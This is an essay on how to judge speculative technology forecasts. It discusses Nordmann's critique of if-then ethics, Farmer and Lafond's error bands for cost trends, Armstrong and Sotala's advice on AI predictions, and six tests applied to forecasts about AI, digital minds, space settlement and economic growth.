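Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, objects to arguments that begin by supposing a technology might become possible and end by demanding action now. He accepts, for example, that if doctors could conquer ageing, people would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. He rejects the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is already an accomplice. That claim drops the "if" without any new evidence about whether doctors can stop ageing.

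He also considers ethical attention scarce. He thinks debates about thought-controlled machines drew it away from deep-brain stimulation. Doctors were already using that technique to treat tremors and depression, and it could change a patient's mood at the flick of a switch. His model of a respectable forecast is global warming, because people checked that the trend was real before they debated what to do, and the forecast doesn't assume any scientific breakthrough.

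In one of his examples, a trend was projected from only two measurements. In 2002, paralysed patients could send a computer 2 bits of information a minute through brain implants. Four years later they could send 40, or about five letters. The draft minutes of a workshop suggested that, at a similar rate of progress, the connection might be as fast as speech by 2020. Two measurements can't support a date, because they fit very different forecasts. Patients would manage about 22 letters a minute in 2020 if the speed rose by the same amount every year, but about 180,000 if it rose by the same percentage.

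Nordmann's rule is less reliable as a guide to what will happen, because a speaker can slide from "if" to "then" about something that later comes true. His examples of the slide included worries about global abundance from molecular factories and about legal responsibility for machines that act on their own. Nobody has built the factories, but AI agents now write software and run experiments, so lawyers have good reason to ask who is responsible for the agents' mistakes.

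The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied that avoiding unlikely scenarios would leave scientists without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics. She thinks people should concentrate on whatever is most valuable, and points out that ordinary cost-benefit reasoning can justify preparing for a very unlikely event if it would be bad enough. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* adds that speculation can raise questions nobody would otherwise ask.

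Suppose a town faces a 1 percent chance of a flood that would do $10 million of damage. The expected loss is $100,000, so a $10,000 plan that halved the risk would be worth five times its price. Roache's reply works well here because we can estimate the 1 percent from flood records. Nobody has records of molecular factories, so applying the same reasoning to them requires a probability from another source.

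### How far ahead a trend is useful

If a technology has a price history, statisticians can check how well its trend would have predicted later prices. For *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper, including transistors and Japanese beer. For each technology, they extended the trend from five years of past data and compared the forecasts with actual costs in later years. They made more than 6,000 of these forecasts, looking up to 20 years ahead.

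Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. On average, costs fall by the same percentage each year, but a random shock pushes each year's change up or down, and the next change starts from wherever the shock left the cost. In the simplest version, the typical error of a forecast is roughly

K·√(τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the number of years ahead, m is the number of years of data, and K is the volatility, or the typical size of a yearly shock. The first term under the root comes from new shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from misjudging the average rate of change, a mistake that repeats every year. The two terms are equal when the forecast goes as far ahead as the data go back. Beyond that point, the second one dominates.

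For solar panels, K is about 0.15. With 20 years of data, the formula gives an error of 0.58 for a forecast ten years ahead. The formula works in logarithms, so this is a factor of e^0.58, or about 1.8 in either direction. For a forecast fifty years ahead, the factor is about 7.

Even these figures are too small. Farmer and Lafond found that a shock in one year tends to carry over into the next, so real errors were larger than the simple formula implies. The table also shows results from their corrected formula for a technology whose cost falls by about 10 percent a year. The true cost should be within the range in the last column about two-thirds of the time.

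| Years ahead | Fall in cost if the trend holds | Error factor, simple version | Error factor, corrected version | Likely fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.2-fold to 5.9-fold |
| 20 | 7.4-fold | 2.6 | 3.6 | 2-fold to 27-fold |
| 50 | 150-fold | 7.3 | 15 | 10-fold to 2,200-fold |

The trend is still useful for looking fifty years ahead, because the technology will probably be at least ten times cheaper by then, but it is much less useful for predicting dates. Suppose some new use becomes profitable once the cost has fallen twentyfold. On the trend, that happens in year 30, but an error of the size in the table could move it to as early as year 18 or as late as year 63.

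The method has a reasonable record on past cases. It would have supported forecasts of cheaper solar power, whose price per watt fell about 2,330-fold between 1956 and 2013. It doesn't support Stine's speed curve, which followed more than one technology.

This record may make trends look more reliable than they are, though. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. Someone who extends a promising trend can't know in advance whether the technology will keep improving or turn out like the ones left out. Progress also tended to be slower than forecast at horizons beyond about eleven years, and no forecast in the study extended more than 20 years ahead, so the fifty-year row in the table is an extrapolation. Experts did no better on nuclear power. For decades, they forecast American costs at about a third of the real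 figure.

### Chains of claims and alternative routes

Most forecasts of radical change require several steps, and no price history covers all of them. The chance that the whole forecast comes true is the product of the chances of each step, as with the hurdles to settling the galaxy. If each of five steps has a 70 percent chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of completing all five is 17 percent.

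Sceptics can misuse this calculation. In 1961, someone could have divided a Moon landing into five steps: a giant rocket, a docking in space, a lander, a launch from the Moon and a safe return through the atmosphere. If each step had a 70 percent chance of working, multiplying them would give Apollo a 17 percent chance. One success doesn't prove that figure wrong, but it was probably too low, because a government willing to keep paying until one step worked would probably do the same for the next. The result also depends on how finely the sceptic divides the problem. Ten steps at 70 percent each give 3 percent. A critic could use the same method against the forecast of steady growth until 2100, which requires every decade to pass without a world war, a collapse in research or an AI boom.

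An outcome is more likely if there are several routes to it. Two independent routes with a 17 percent chance each give a 31 percent chance that at least one succeeds, and three give 42 percent. If two routes share their first three steps and differ only in the last two, the chance is 25 percent instead of 31. Digital minds have at least two possible routes, brain emulation and AI, but both depend on a program being able to have a mind.

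### Judging predictions about AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) consider a similar reply in *How We're Predicting AI*, as part of their advice on judging AI predictions. They say that if AI needs a new insight, the forecast is less uncertain when any one of several insights would be enough, but the forecaster needs good reason to think there are several.

They first advise extracting a claim that could turn out to be false. Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, by convincing a judge in conversation that it is human, is already in that form. A prediction of an AI "Omega point" in 2040 isn't, because a reader has to work out what would count as one.

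They also look for hidden assumptions by imagining slightly different histories. Moore's law, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, seems to need little more than a market economy and no major catastrophe. Robin Hanson's growth modes are more fragile. If the industrial revolution depended on a lucky accident, as some historians think, its date can't have followed from a regular pattern. The same exercise would have given people reason to doubt Stine's curve. Without the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, there would probably have been no crewed flight to the Moon in the 1960s, and the speed record would have stalled even earlier.

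Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress that takes hard work and money, which they call "grind", from progress that takes new insight. Managers can estimate fairly well how long a video game will take to make, even though the work is creative. But mathematicians rarely guess when someone will prove the unsolved Riemann hypothesis, because nobody knows what idea the proof needs. Many AI forecasts treat AI as grind by assuming it will arrive when computers match the brain's speed, without showing that we already have the insights it needs.

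This distinction is useful but can be hard to apply. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala thought brain emulation was one of the few cases where forecasters had argued convincingly that only grind remained. But the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* still hasn't led to a complete working model, so something besides more scanning is evidently missing.

They give little weight to experts' predictions of when AI will arrive. People become good judges when they find out quickly whether they were right, and nobody forecasting human-level AI can do that. Of 62 expert predictions they examined, 21 put AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 predictions by non-experts. Predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. A date about twenty years off may therefore come more from habit than from knowledge. Such a date can still turn out to be right. Someone who followed the habit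 in 2010 would have named 2030, which one of the *AI 2027* writers now gives as a median date.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh later concluded from their five famous cases that experts are generally overconfident and that models do better than expert judgement. A forecaster who builds a model at least has to write down its assumptions, even if some of them are guesses, as Luu complains.

### Six tests and five old forecasts

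These proposals can be reduced to six questions about any forecast:

1. Has anyone measured the thing being forecast over time, rather than something related to it?
2. Does a known mechanism explain the trend, and is it still working?
3. Does the forecaster say what limit would stop the trend?
4. Does the forecast come with a probability and a date?
5. Could some early sign show that it is wrong before the date arrives?
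6. Does the forecaster give separate evidence that the thing is possible, that it will happen eventually and that it will happen soon?

The sixth question matters because futurists have done much better on the first of these claims than on the last. A reader's comment on *Futurism's Track Record* gives airships as an example. People imagined them in the seventeenth century and eventually built them, but nearly everyone who predicted how they would be used was wrong.

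The table applies most of these tests to five older forecasts.

| Forecast | Measured series | Known mechanism | Stated limit | Date | Early sign | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wells's atomic bombs, 1914 | No | In part | No | Only in a story | No | Built three decades later |
| Moore's law, 1965 | Yes | Yes | Not at first | Yes | Each new chip | Roughly right for decades |
| Infinite population, 1960 | Yes | Yes, until birth rates fell | No | Yes | Slowing growth | Failed |
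| Near-infinite speed, 1961 | Yes, but of several vehicles | No | No | Yes | No | Failed |
| O'Neill's first colony, 1974 | No | Yes, on paper | Cost | The earliest possible | Price of a Shuttle launch | Nobody built it |

Stine's forecast clearly fails the tests. The tests would have helped less with the doomsday equation in 1960, because it had data and a plausible mechanism, but anyone watching for an early sign could have seen growth slowing by the 1970s. Wells's forecast fails nearly every test, but he was right about the bombs. The tests measure how well a forecast is supported, and a poorly supported one can still come true. The five cases were also chosen with their outcomes already known, so they can't show how often the tests work.

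### Applying the tests to four futures

The next table applies the tests to the three radical futures and to continued growth of 2 percent a year.

| Test | AI does most human work | Digital minds | Space settlement | 2 percent growth until 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured series | Test scores and use at work, but not the share of all work | Cost of mapping brains, but no series for minds | Launch prices, but no settlement to measure | Two centuries of output |
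| Known mechanism | Partly: AI does some tasks, but may not do the rest | Not for copied brains, and disputed for AI | For transport, but not for raising children or earning a living | New ideas, though economists disagree about why the rate is steady |
| Stated limit | Tasks only people can do, chips and energy | Unknown, because nobody knows how much detail a copy needs | Biology, and parts only Earth can make | None that must bind before 2100 |
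| Probability and date | Cotra's median for transformative AI is about 2040 | Caviola and Saad's experts: 65 percent by 2100 | Musk: more than 20 years for Mars, with no probability | Economists in one survey: 90 percent sure of less than 5 percent a year per person |
| Early sign that it is wrong | Gains stay within programming and mathematics | Models of small animals keep failing, though nobody has agreed on a test | Mammals can't breed in low gravity | Growth far from 2 percent for a decade or more |
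| Possible, eventual and soon kept apart | Sometimes | Yes, in Caviola and Saad's survey | Seldom | Yes, since hardly anyone needs it to last for ever |

Continued economic growth has the best data by far. Suppose growth has averaged 2 percent a year over two centuries and typically differs from that average by 2.5 percentage points in a given year. Under Farmer and Lafond's simple formula, the economy of 2100 would then be about 4.3 times as large as today's, with a likely range of only 3.4 to 5.6. But the formula assumes that the average rate won't change, and people who expect an AI boom dispute that assumption. A long, steady series can rule out large random errors, but it can't rule out a new cause of growth.

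For the three radical futures, the best measurements track something close to the forecast outcome, such as launch prices for space settlement. AI comes closest to passing the first test, because some of what researchers measure is actual work. To pass it, they would still need to measure the share of all jobs, including nursing and construction, that AI can do well.

Nobody loses anything if most of the probabilities in the table are wrong. Robin Hanson proposed in the 1990s that scientists bet on disputed questions, to give them a reason to state their odds carefully. Bets could help with the early signs, such as whether a model of a worm's brain passes an agreed test by 2035. They are less useful for predictions about 2100, since few of the people betting would live long enough to be paid.

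### When an unlikely claim deserves attention

A claim that fails most of these tests may still be worth acting on. In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson defines "mere possibility arguments" as arguments for or against an action based only on what it might lead to. He introduces them with the case of a visitor to a weapons factory who picks up a newly made pistol, puts it to his head and says he will pull the trigger for fun. His friend has good reason to tell him to stop, even without statistics on loaded pistols.

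The friend is right, but Hansson objects that anyone can invent an unlimited number of such arguments. Almost any action could start a conflict that ends in war, and any new medicine could have an unforeseen lethal side effect. If possibility were enough, we would have to take seriously any story with large enough stakes. Such stories can also support opposite conclusions. An advanced AI might kill everyone, but halting AI research might prevent the discovery of a drug that would have stopped a deadly plague. Hansson warns that when only one side has money and passionate supporters, the public may hear only that side's possibilities.

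In 2006 Bostrom wrote that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes "a big assumption", so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann treats this as a typical mistake, that of taking something seriously because no one has proved it impossible. Twenty years later, Bostrom's advice looks better than Nordmann's dismissal. But the same argument would equally support preparing for molecular factories, so it gives no way to distinguish that prospect from human-level AI.

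Hansson describes two scientific scares. In 1969 some people feared that "polywater", a supposed new form of water, would spread until it had replaced all the natural water on Earth. Its alleged properties made little chemical sense, and scientists soon showed that it didn't exist. In July 1974 biologists voluntarily paused certain experiments with altered DNA, because the technique was new and nobody knew the dangers. They met in February 1975, agreed on safeguards and resumed work. Hansson thinks later evidence has amply confirmed that they were right to resume.

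The first scare needed only a check of the chemistry. The second justified a precaution, since the experiments were already under way, a mistake might have been impossible to undo, and a short delay would let people learn more. So an unlikely claim deserves attention when the harm is possible under known science, waiting for better evidence could be too late, and the first step takes few resources and is easy to reverse.

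Precautions are often harder to reverse than people expect. In the early 1980s, many countries banned men who have sex with men from ever giving blood, to keep HIV out of the blood supply. Better tests later made a lifetime ban unnecessary, but according to Hansson many countries still had one in 2020. A precaution based on thin evidence should therefore expire on a set date unless someone renews it.

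These conditions exclude polywater, but they don't fully answer the objection about large stories. An advocate can always describe a disaster a thousand times worse and claim that it justifies a thousand times the expense. One defence is to check whether the advocate's probability changes as the disaster grows. If it is one in a million whether a thousand people would die or a trillion, it doesn't come from evidence about the disaster, and the advocate is basing the proposed spending on the size of the story.

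Under this rule, small steps are easy to justify even when a forecast fails several tests. A laboratory that bred mice in Martian gravity would cost very little compared with a city on Mars, and could reveal a fatal problem before anyone tried to raise a child there. Governments could also pay researchers to develop agreed criteria for a successful brain emulation. Giving today's programs legal rights, or moving money from disaster shelters on Earth to a refuge on Mars, would cost far more and be harder to undo, so the forecasts used to justify such steps should first have to pass most of the six tests.
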